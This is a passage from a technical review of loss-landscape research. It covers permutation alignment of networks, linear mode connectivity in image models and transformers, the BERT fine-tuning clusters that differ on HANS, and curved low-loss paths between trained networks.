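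This is suggestive, but Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out that training might have several distinct solutions, each with its own shuffled copies and with barriers between all of them. The two kinds of barrier would look alike in that case too. I also think the comparison is least informative for VGG and ResNet, where both kinds are about as high as possible.

The mathematical support is limited too. Entezari and colleagues studied two untrained, randomly initialized networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons. They proved that some reordering brings the blend's output to within roughly h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the average of the two networks' outputs. With more neurons, each one is more likely to have a close match in the other network. But when there are many inputs, the bound shrinks slowly as the layer widens. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving the bound would require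 a layer 2^1572 times wider. The theorem therefore illustrates a mechanism but can't explain results for networks of realistic size.

*Linear* networks omit the step that replaces negative values with zero. The network with output uvx is linear, and its two zero-loss branches stay separate because a single hidden neuron has only one ordering. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks with two or more hidden neurons, reordering is enough to put any two zero-loss solutions in one connected piece, although the path between them may curve.

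### Matching the neurons of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues filled the gap by finding reorderings that actually remove barriers. Their fastest method, weight matching, leaves network A alone and reorders network B:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order and pick a hidden layer.
2. Score every possible pair of one neuron from A and one from B. Multiply their corresponding incoming weights and add up the products, do the same for the outgoing weights, and add the two totals. Neurons with similar connections score highly.
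3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which is a standard problem that computers solve quickly, and reorder B's layer to match.
4. Go on to another layer, and keep going through the layers until none of them changes.

In the |x| example, A's first neuron has input weight 1 and output weight 1. It scores 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0 with B's first neuron and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 with B's second. A's second neuron scores 2 with B's first and 0 with B's second. The best pairing swaps B's neurons, for a total score of 4.

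Several passes are necessary because one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so reordering the neurons in either layer changes the scores in the other. Every change increases the agreement between the networks and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop before it reaches the best ordering. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses weight matching to prepare networks for another purpose, but warns against strong conclusions about whether the resulting ordering is optimal.

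Weight matching uses no data and took 3 seconds for the three-layer network and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a deep image network. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two slower methods. The first pairs neurons by their responses to the training data, and the second searches for the ordering by training. Blending the networks without reordering their neurons made performance much worse. Blending them after reordering gave the following results.

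| Network | Images | Barrier after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST | None |
| ResNet20, standard width | CIFAR-10 | Still present |
| ResNet20, much wider | CIFAR-10 | None |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 67% lower, but still present |

On ImageNet, the halfway blend classified 51% of images correctly after weight matching, compared with about 7% when the matching made only one pass through the layers.

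The success with ResNet20 is the best evidence for the first view, because these networks started from different weights and saw the data in different orders. But it required very wide layers, which Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, put at 16 to 32 times the standard width. Since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, a network 16 times as wide has about 256 times as many weights. However, Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that in two-layer networks the barrier left after reordering does not fall steadily with width.

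Blending also harms the network by reducing the variation in its neurons' signals. In the first layer, each blended neuron receives the average of the signals received by the two neurons it combines. If those signals vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, their average has only three quarters of the variance of either one. *REPAIR* (2022) documents how the variation shrinks from layer to layer, until the deeper neurons are nearly constant whatever the input. Restoring the neurons' normal range of variation reduces the problem. Some of the barrier that remains after alignment may therefore come from averaging rather than from a difference between the two solutions.

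Fine-tuning avoids much of the difficulty because the runs begin with their neurons already in the same order. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint share a basin. But some fine-tuned language models end in separate basins despite their common start, and an attempt to align fine-tuned BERT models is part of the evidence for the second view.

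### When reordering is not enough

Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that no reordering of neurons can join. Both identify which points (x₁, x₂) in a square have negative x₁ and positive x₂. One network tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other tests them in the opposite order. Two layers of two neurons allow only four orderings, and a barrier remains in all four.

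Both networks nevertheless output −max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂) at every point in the square. So even a barrier that remains under every possible reordering does not prove that two networks behave differently.

This example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only networks that ordinary training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues took the example as a sign that training favours solutions that can be aligned. Whether it does depends on the settings. Weight matching failed on simple MNIST networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with too low a learning rate, or by Adam, another training rule, with too high a learning rate. It also failed on networks early in training.

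Even if any two networks can be aligned, it may not be possible to put all of them in one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, in which each pair of networks can have its own reordering, from stronger claims, in which one reordering of a network must work with many others. If B and C each align with A, a barrier may still separate B from C, just as (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) had a large barrier between them although each had almost none with (2, 0.5). Most experiments align two networks at a time, which tests only the weak claim.

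Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks into one. The merged network's test loss was 0.073, while the losses of the original five ranged from 0.111 to 0.153. Its accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below theirs. This is some support for a shared basin, though MNIST is an easy task. Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a weaker conjecture, in which one "star" network has no barrier with any other solution after reordering, but the other solutions may have barriers between them.

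The conjecture is also very hard to refute. There are so many possible orderings that a failed search can't show that no suitable one exists, as Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledged. In a handful of tests, their method did recover a known random shuffle of a single network within three or four passes. This makes a weak search a less convincing explanation for the failures at standard width, although a shuffled copy is surely easier to match than an independently trained network.

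### Transformers have other symmetries

Language models are usually *transformers*, networks with attention layers that determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. An attention layer has several parts called heads, which can be reordered much like neurons. Within each head, one matrix of weights turns a word into a "query" and another turns it into a "key". The match between two words depends on these matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to the other leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

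In the simplest case, an attention head has one query weight and one key weight, and only their product affects the output, as with u and v in the network that outputs uvx. Reordering neurons can't turn one pair of weights into another with the same product, so aligning transformers requires other kinds of changes too.

Theus and colleagues (2025) used such a set, and Kiss and colleagues credit them with the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity for transformers. The early evidence had been limited to image networks without attention. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) object in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the method overlooks some of the symmetry inside each head, including the freedom in the queries and keys.

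Tran and colleagues worked out which changes leave an attention layer's function the same, and found that they depend on how the model represents word order. The original transformer adds a position signal to its input, which leaves the symmetries unchanged. Many recent models instead use *rotary* encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. A change to the query and key matrices then cancels only if it gives the same result whether applied before or after the rotation. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in such changes from 64² = 4,096 to 64. Tran and colleagues report that whether transformers connect after alignment, and how consistently, depends crucially on the encoding. A barrier between two language models is therefore hard to interpret until they have been aligned using the symmetries of their design.

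### What alignment leaves unexplained

Kiss and colleagues found that blending two trained networks changes accuracy even after their neurons are reordered to match, which would not happen if reordering made the networks identical. They trained 100 ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs. At 16 times the standard width, a blend of 90% of one network and 10% of its aligned partner was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate on test images than the first network alone. Blends made mostly of the partner showed a similar gain over the partner alone, and accuracy fell as the proportions approached equal. Without alignment, blending made accuracy slightly worse, and moving the weights a step in a random direction made almost no difference.

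The gain was tiny but consistent, which suggests that the aligned network is more than a reordered copy. At the standard width and twice that width, the gains were negligible, and large barriers remained even after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues had noticed that these narrower networks still train in similar ways, and concluded that permutation symmetry is probably a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

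The training rule can also separate solutions. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for updating the weights, AdamW and Muon. They constructed a small two-layer example in which a provable barrier separates the zero-loss regions the two rules reach, while a zero-loss path connects two solutions from the same rule. For wide two-layer networks, they proved that the solutions consistent with either rule form a connected set. When they pretrained the language model GPT-2, low-loss paths joined even models trained with different rules. In Lorenz's terms, changing the training rule is like changing the physical laws, so separate regions for AdamW and Muon would not make training intransitive.

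Researchers in this area have studied out-of-distribution behaviour much less. Entezari and colleagues measured barriers on ordinary training and test images, and Kiss and colleagues measured their CIFAR-10 accuracy gains on the ordinary test set. Ainsworth and colleagues say their merged MNIST network appears to have better "out-of-distribution performance", but their evidence is its loss on the standard MNIST test images. They also merged two CIFAR-100 networks, one trained mostly on the first fifty classes and the other mostly on the rest. The merged network had a lower test loss on the combined data than either parent, but each parent's training data differed from the test data only in its mix of classes.

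Zhang and colleagues report that blending models trained with different rules can improve out-of-distribution generalization. That result is about how well the blended model performs, but supporting the first view requires evidence that the two original networks agree on unfamiliar inputs. Alignment alone doesn't establish that agreement, as the example with the untrained weight w showed.

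## Second view: fine-tuned language models settle in basins with different strategies

Reordering a network's neurons never changes its answers, so two networks that answer the same unfamiliar questions differently must be different solutions. The best evidence that training has several climates comes from language models that agree on ordinary test questions but disagree on unusual ones. In the main experiments, all the models start from the same pretrained weights.

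### A hundred networks with almost the same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times. Google had released BERT in 2018, after training it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. Each fine-tuning run trained it to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each run went three times through the examples in MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

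The 100 networks were almost equally good on new pairs from MNLI, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 test pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526.

However, a network trained on MNLI can learn the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is wrong for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that the MNLI training set contains 2,158 examples that support this word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could learn a separate rule about negation for those examples and keep the shortcut.

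The same paper introduced HANS, a diagnostic set for three shortcuts of this kind. It has 10,000 sentence pairs for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A sentence implies anything made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
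| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete grammatical part of itself | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

The 100 networks differed widely on the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Their accuracies ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%, while guessing between "implies" and "does not imply" would score 50%. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, accuracies ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT had scored 0% on such swaps in the paper that introduced HANS, but a different seed might have led to a different conclusion about BERT. The networks were more alike on the pairs where the other two shortcuts fail, because nearly all of them did badly there, with accuracies of 1% to 14% for subsequences and 3% to 24% for constituents.

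This instability also appears in later work. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts, reports that ordinary training of BERT gives an average accuracy of 84.6% on MNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points. On pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the average is 9.5% and the spread is 9.8 points.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss landscape has many low points that attract such a network equally, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine more or less arbitrarily which one it reaches. This resembles Lorenz's remark that the choice between climates may be a matter of chance. But a wide range of scores doesn't prove that there are separate outcomes, because the networks could lie at different places in one flat valley, like the networks with different values of the untrained weight w. Distinguishing between these possibilities required examining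 the landscape between the networks.

### Blending the networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with the same 100 networks. They began with the five best and the five worst on the sentence pairs where word overlap fails. For each pair of networks, they blended the weights in steps of one tenth and computed the loss of every blend on 512 random MNLI examples. They found no barrier between networks within the best five or within the worst five, but the loss rose between a good network and a bad one.

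This was surprising because Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang had found that image models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin. Juneja and colleagues suggest that local textures and curves may be enough to classify images, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on its whole structure. They also think barriers may explain why averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks works less well for text than for images.

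Blends of two bad networks had a lower loss on HANS than either network alone, although their accuracy did not consistently improve. So the region that contains the bad networks also contains networks with somewhat lower loss that training didn't produce.

To compare all the networks, Juneja and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss barrier with a measure they call the *convexity gap*:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

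Here B is the loss barrier, and β and γ, which range from 0 to 1, each specify a point on the line between the two networks. The convexity gap is therefore the largest barrier between any two points on that line.

The ordinary barrier can be zero despite a hump between two networks if the loss first falls on the way from each network toward the other. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. Between the second and fourth points, though, the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and falls back, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

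Juneja and colleagues also define a basin more strictly, by considering blends of any number of networks instead of only pairs. In an *ε-convex basin*, the loss of any blend exceeds the weighted average of its networks' losses by at most ε. They prove that no two networks in such a basin have a convexity gap above ε. The converse is not guaranteed, because a blend of three networks can have a higher loss than any blend of two. On planes drawn through three networks, they saw some areas of higher loss in the middle even when all three behaved alike, and more when good and bad networks were mixed.

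They then sorted the networks by *spectral clustering*. This method links two networks more strongly when the gap between them is smaller, gives each network coordinates based on its links, and groups networks with nearby coordinates. The grouping depends only on the loss on familiar data, not on HANS. If the groups differ on HANS, the landscape must contain some information about unfamiliar inputs.

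### The two groups of inference networks

On MNLI, the smaller cluster had 12 of the 100 networks, so a handful of runs could easily miss it. Its average accuracy on familiar pairs was 0.839, close to the larger cluster's 0.844. On pairs where word overlap fails, it averaged 0.096, compared with 0.301 for the larger cluster, and none of the 12 networks scored above about 0.16. The clusters had the same members when Juneja and colleagues used 256 examples instead of 512, and gaps computed on the training data also predicted the HANS scores well.

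Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "syntax-aware", even though it still does worse than guessing, because of the kind of mistake its networks make. These networks tend to follow the constituent shortcut and conclude from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" that the actor slept. To make that mistake systematically, a network has to recognize "the actor slept" as a clause. Networks in the smaller cluster make it less often. Juneja and colleagues think this is because those networks never learned enough grammar to do so, and note that networks that avoid the constituent shortcut also tend to do worse on ordinary pairs.

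They describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like a bag of words, in which order doesn't matter, but this can't be exact. A network that strictly followed the word-overlap rule would also conclude that the actor slept, since all the words are there, and it would score 0% on the difficult pairs for all three shortcuts. The two strategies are tendencies seen in averages.

The clusters also don't account for most of the variation that McCoy and colleagues found. The standard deviation of the scores on the difficult word-overlap pairs was 12 percentage points among all 100 networks and still 11 within the larger cluster alone. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the difference between the clusters makes up only about 30% of the variance. The rest is variation within the clusters, and some of it follows a pattern. Members of the larger cluster that lie nearer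 the boundary behave a little more like the smaller cluster.

Scores may vary within a cluster because each network's score was still fluctuating when training stopped, which would correspond to weather in the climate comparison. Or the networks may differ permanently by degrees, in which case two climates are too few to describe them. Snapshots from late in individual training runs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

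### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other tasks. They fine-tuned 100 BERT networks to judge whether two questions are duplicates, using QQP, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, rearranges the words of such questions, so that two questions can contain the same words but differ in meaning. They also fine-tuned 48 networks to tell acceptable sentences, such as "Betsy buttered the toast", from unacceptable ones, such as "Betsy buttered at the toast", using CoLA, a collection of example sentences from the linguistics literature. For the unfamiliar test, they used examples from a different set of linguistics papers.

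The last column of this table gives the difference between the clusters' averages, divided by the larger cluster's standard deviation. The inference scores are accuracies. The paraphrase scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missed duplicates and false ones, and the grammar scores are correlations with the right answers.

| Task | Test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
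| Inference | Familiar | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| Inference | Word overlap fails | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| Paraphrase | Familiar | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| Paraphrase | Rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| Grammar | Familiar | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| Grammar | New sources | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

The paraphrase networks also formed two clusters, and the smaller one did worse on the diagnostic set. But the difference was only 0.012, compared with 0.205 for inference, and the two clusters' scores overlapped.

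On the grammar task, one network out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps. It was average on familiar sentences but better than all the others on sentences from the new sources. If gaps were unrelated to generalization, the outlier would still have a 1 in 48 chance of being the top scorer, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on a single network. Juneja and colleagues had switched to different training software for this task because its default settings produced larger barriers. With that software, all the networks started from identical weights and only the order of the examples varied. If the outlier is more than a fluke, the order of the data was enough to produce it, and in Lorenz's terms the outcome was determined by noise rather than by the starting state.

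### Whether networks stay in their cluster

Juneja and colleagues tested whether networks in the smaller cluster just needed more training to reach the larger one by computing the gaps at three stages of fine-tuning on the paraphrase task. Some networks near the boundary drifted from the smaller cluster towards the larger one, but networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins can trap a training run.

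This is what one would expect if training were intransitive, but the runs went through the data only three times. Google's training code for BERT also lowers the learning rate steadily towards zero, which makes a network settle wherever it is. A regime that lasts for a whole fine-tuning run could therefore still be temporary. The drift near the boundary was also mainly in one direction, and if that continued at a constant learning rate, the smaller cluster might eventually empty.

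### Rival explanations

Juneja and colleagues used Ainsworth's matching method to reorder the neurons within each attention head. The best match it found left every neuron in place, so the basins are probably separate even after reordering, though Juneja and colleagues allow that a better ordering may exist. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues regard reordering as too limited for networks like BERT, so another symmetry might still lower the barriers.

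In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 networks on the difficult word-overlap pairs, and joined the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of another. If the two networks had their neurons in different orders, the join would scramble the signals. When both networks came from the same group of ten, the joined network lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, whichever layer the join was at. When they came from different groups, accuracy dropped significantly only if more than three quarters of the layers came from the first network. The networks therefore seem to process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers. The test used only the extremes, so it provides little evidence about the 80 networks in between.

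Even if some symmetry removed the barriers, it couldn't raise a network's score from 5% to 55%. Aligning the networks could still show that their different functions lie in one basin.

If the bad networks sat in narrower valleys than the good ones, the steep sides alone might raise the loss of the blends. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness, or how far the loss can rise within a tiny region around a network, and found that it predicted HANS scores poorly. A network's position relative to the two clusters predicted them much better.

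A more serious objection is that the networks in the smaller clusters are simply worse. They also score lower on familiar data, which on the paraphrase task separates the clusters far more sharply than the diagnostic set does. Juneja and colleagues accept that word rearrangement may be the wrong description of how the paraphrase clusters differ, and leave finding a better one to others. They also note that they computed the gaps and the familiar-data scores on the same examples, which could exaggerate how closely the two match.

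For inference, they reply that all 12 members of the smaller cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the difficult pairs, but only 1 standard deviation below it on familiar ones. This depends on the measure. If we compare the two clusters' averages instead, as in the table, familiar data separate the inference clusters better too, by 2.5 standard deviations to 1.9 for the difficult pairs. Their stronger reply is that networks that do well on the constituent pairs tend to do worse on familiar pairs and to be in the smaller cluster. If the clusters differed in general quality, one would be worse at everything, but each is better at something.

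The grammar outlier also counts against this objection, since it was ordinary on familiar sentences. (The text puts it 0.6 standard deviations from the average there, but the scores in the paper's own table work out at 0.06.)

The plain distance between two networks' weights also produces clear clusters and predicts behaviour very well, so the barriers between clusters may be high only because the networks are far apart. In the extreme case, all the networks would lie around the rim of one round hill, and the distance between any two would determine the gap. Juneja and colleagues found that distance and gap are related differently within clusters than between them, which the round hill would not produce, though they saw no stark division between the two cases. They leave open whether the basins keep the networks apart while distance matters most for the strategy.

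Even if these replies are right, the basins are not closed. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad inference networks along which the loss on familiar data stayed nearly constant, though performance on HANS got worse along the way. The barriers are on the straight lines between networks, which gradient descent does not have to follow.

### How much depends on pretraining

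RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, the networks did much better on the difficult word-overlap pairs. The gaps between these networks were about as large as those between BERT networks, but the networks did not form clear clusters. (The clustering method can split any collection in two, so the evidence for clusters has to come from the pattern of gaps.) Barriers can therefore exist without a small number of distinct strategies. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may be a sign that a model would benefit from more pretraining.

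Training the network's last layer before the rest also made the barriers much smaller. This layer, which turns BERT's signals into an answer, normally starts fine-tuning with random weights. Training it alone is a problem with only one basin, so every run should reach much the same starting point before the other weights change. After this step, there was one slight outlier instead of the two clusters. Scores on the difficult pairs shifted only slightly, however, so most of the variation in behaviour remained even though most of the barriers were gone.

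Both results limit the second view. The number of climates would depend on the pretrained model and the training procedure, just as it depends on *a* in the cubic rule. Larger models may also have fewer outcomes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models that differ in their pretraining seed. The predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply and then, except in smaller models, slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights developed very consistently, apart from a few outliers. But the 100 BERT networks also looked consistent until tests on HANS revealed differences between them.

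Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the unfamiliar test questions mixed the two. Across 278 pretraining seeds, the final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on familiar questions had a median of 89% and was a poor guide to accuracy on the mixed ones.

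They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each, with the examples in different orders. The order made little difference to networks that clearly generalized well or badly, but a large difference to those in between, so in this experiment pretraining mostly determined the outcome except in borderline cases. BERT could be a borderline case for the word-overlap shortcut and RoBERTa not, which would explain why only BERT splits into clusters, but this is a guess because the cities task is artificial.

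The pretrained networks seem to differ in how they represent the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce a good network's internal signals, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two networks' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good network's outputs instead left them at about 7%, although their outputs became more like the good network's. Copying internal signals also raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small but real language model, from 0.256 to 0.403 on an unfamiliar two-step reasoning task. So two networks can agree closely on familiar data and still be different starting points for later training.

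The scores in Yang and Park's experiment are spread over a range, with 216 of the 278 networks at the bottom and three at the top. They form their four tiers by dividing that range, so the experiment is better evidence for lasting differences between runs than for a few separate climates.

### Tests of the idea since 2025

The clearest recent evidence for separate strategies comes from very small networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers from scratch to classify strings of brackets. A network can learn to accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, or only if the brackets also nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the data didn't favour either rule. The test strings had as many opening as closing brackets but didn't nest properly, such as "))(((())".

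All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The test strings were scored by the nesting rule. One group of networks counted brackets and had nearly 0% accuracy, while another applied the nesting rule and had high accuracy. A small third group relied only on the first bracket. Li and colleagues conclude that a network either follows a rule or does not, rather than following it to some degree. The second view depends on this distinction, which the BERT scores do not show. They found a similar split among 79 networks that turn English statements into questions.

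The seed was only one of the causes. Li and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Networks with one layer never learned to nest. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on these settings and on the seed. Only the variation due to the seed counts as evidence for several climates. The study is also not fully independent of the work on BERT clusters, since Naomi Saphra worked on both.

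Evidence from current language models is mixed. Kwok and colleagues found that small perturbations can send fine-tuning runs to distinct low points. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that separately trained versions of the same model were connected almost perfectly. The paper trained 18 models to follow particular rules, with different seeds, and tested blends of two versions of each model. The worst blend on the line between two versions typically kept 98% of the gain from training, and about 90% for the least connected behaviour, a cipher. Some pairs learned to answer in French, German or Spanish by different methods, one version from translated answers and the other by imitating a model instructed to use that language. Their worst blends still kept at least 86%.

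This need not contradict the BERT result, because the second view also predicts good connections between networks that follow the same rule. These versions had all learned the rule their trainers chose, whereas MNLI allowed the BERT networks to learn different ones. The paper also measured how well the blends followed the rule, which can stay high while the loss rises. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) already relies on the link between straight lines and shared strategies. It fine-tunes models with 8 to 9 billion weights separately in English and in other languages, and treats a low-error line between the English version and another as evidence that English training carries over to that language. This applies Juneja and colleagues' idea to much larger models without testing it. A test would require many runs on data that allow different strategies, and would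 need to measure both the barriers and the answers to diagnostic questions for each run.

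## Third view: the basins are connected, and noise keeps training in one of them

Two basins can belong to the same region of low loss. In the network that outputs uvx, for example, the curve uv = 1 joins (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). According to the third view, the basins of large networks are usually connected in this way, and noise in training keeps a run in one of them. If the run could eventually leave, training would be almost-intransitive rather than intransitive.

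### Curved paths between trained networks

Two groups independently found curved low-loss paths between image networks in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a path with a single bend. The two trained networks were its fixed ends, and a third set of weights, which started halfway between them, was the corner. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the network's loss there, and moved the corner to lower that loss. They also tried a smooth curve shaped by the same three points.

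For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the test error reached 90% on the straight line between the two networks, no better than guessing. On the smooth curve between them, it never exceeded 7.01%, the error of the worse endpoint. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the highest test error was 98.8% on the straight line and 26.1% on the curve, compared with 24.4% at the endpoints.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from chemistry that treats the path as an elastic band:

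1. Place a few intermediate networks, called pivots, at equal distances along the straight line between the two trained networks.
2. Move each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the path. If pivots could also slide along the path, they would run down towards the ends and leave the high ground unexamined.
3. Space the pivots evenly again, which is the job of the springs in the physical picture.
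4. After a thousand or more rounds, measure the loss between neighbouring pivots. Wherever it rises well above what the pivots' own losses suggest, insert another pivot.
5. Repeat for 14 cycles, with smaller steps in the later ones.

The band can settle on a path with needlessly high loss. If the search finds a high-loss path from network A to network C but low-loss paths from A to B and from B to C, joining the two low-loss paths gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of their two maximums. Draxler and colleagues used this method to replace high-loss paths among ten networks of each design.

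For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the ends of the path and 0.032 at its highest point, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and its test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. The high points were generally lower in deeper and wider networks. Draxler and colleagues proposed that the low points are best seen as parts of "a single connected manifold of low loss".

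In the ResNets and another deep design, the errors of the networks at the two ends overlapped by at most 70%, so the networks were not copies of one another. Predictions also change along the path. When Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one end with those of a point at least 40% of the way along the path, the error fell as much as when they combined two independently trained networks. A network could therefore change many of its answers without passing through a region of high loss.

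### Why spare neurons open a path

Draxler and colleagues explain the paths by spare capacity, using an example in which two neurons exchange roles with the help of a third. The same trick works for the network that outputs |x|. Its first neuron has input weight 1, its second has input weight −1, and both have output weight 1. Add a spare neuron with output weight 0, which has no effect on the answer, and the other two can trade places:

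1. Set the spare's input weight to −1, then gradually move the output weight from the second neuron to the spare. The two do the same job, so the total stays the same.
2. The second neuron now has output weight 0. Change its input weight to 1 and let it take over from the first neuron in the same way.
3. Change the first neuron's input weight to −1 and let it take over from the spare.

The network outputs |x| throughout this exchange. A network with only two neurons has no zero-loss path for the exchange, because one neuron handles the positive inputs and the other the negative ones, and neither can switch sides without causing errors on the inputs it handled before. Narrow networks can therefore have zero-loss regions that no zero-loss path connects, as in the two-layer example that Zhang and colleagues constructed.

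Wide networks are probably connected by much more than single low-loss curves. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss regions of several dimensions that connect many independently trained networks.

### Doubts about the early results, and newer kinds of network

The 2018 evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) report that a bug in Garipov's training script limited the results to networks that were close together. Those networks were still in separate basins, since the error on the straight line between them reached 90%. When Tian and colleagues ran Draxler's original program four times, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas a well-trained network has a loss of about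 0.01.

Their own method supports the original conclusion more reliably. It moves one network's weights slightly towards the other's, rescales them to keep their spread from shrinking, and retrains briefly to bring the loss back down. It then repeats these steps, bringing in the layers in order from input to output. On CIFAR-10, the training loss of ResNet18 never went above 0.006 along the path. The method also worked on several newer image networks, including a small transformer, and on networks trained with different settings.

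Zhang and colleagues combined alignment with a one-bend path for language models. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 30 million weights, on five collections of text. The average barriers on the straight line between aligned models trained with the same rule were 0.18 to 0.45, and a bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. However, the path leads to the aligned copy of the second model, and the experiment does not show whether a low-loss path also leads from that copy to the original.

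Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the search beyond classifiers and language models in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*. They connected two independently trained image generators, which learned to produce pictures of flowers by removing noise, and two small contrastive models, which learned to match photographs with captions. To do this, they adapted their co-author Tian's earlier layer-by-layer method. For the image generators, they moved matching layers from the two ends of the network at the same time. For the contrastive models, they alternated between the image and text parts.

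| Model | Highest training loss, elastic band | Highest training loss, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Contrastive model | 6.69 | 0.09 |

The elastic band method failed on both models. The layer-by-layer path is a series of separate networks, so there could still be a barrier between two of them. Yao and colleagues checked this by testing twenty blends between each neighbouring pair of contrastive models, and the highest loss rose by less than 5.3%.

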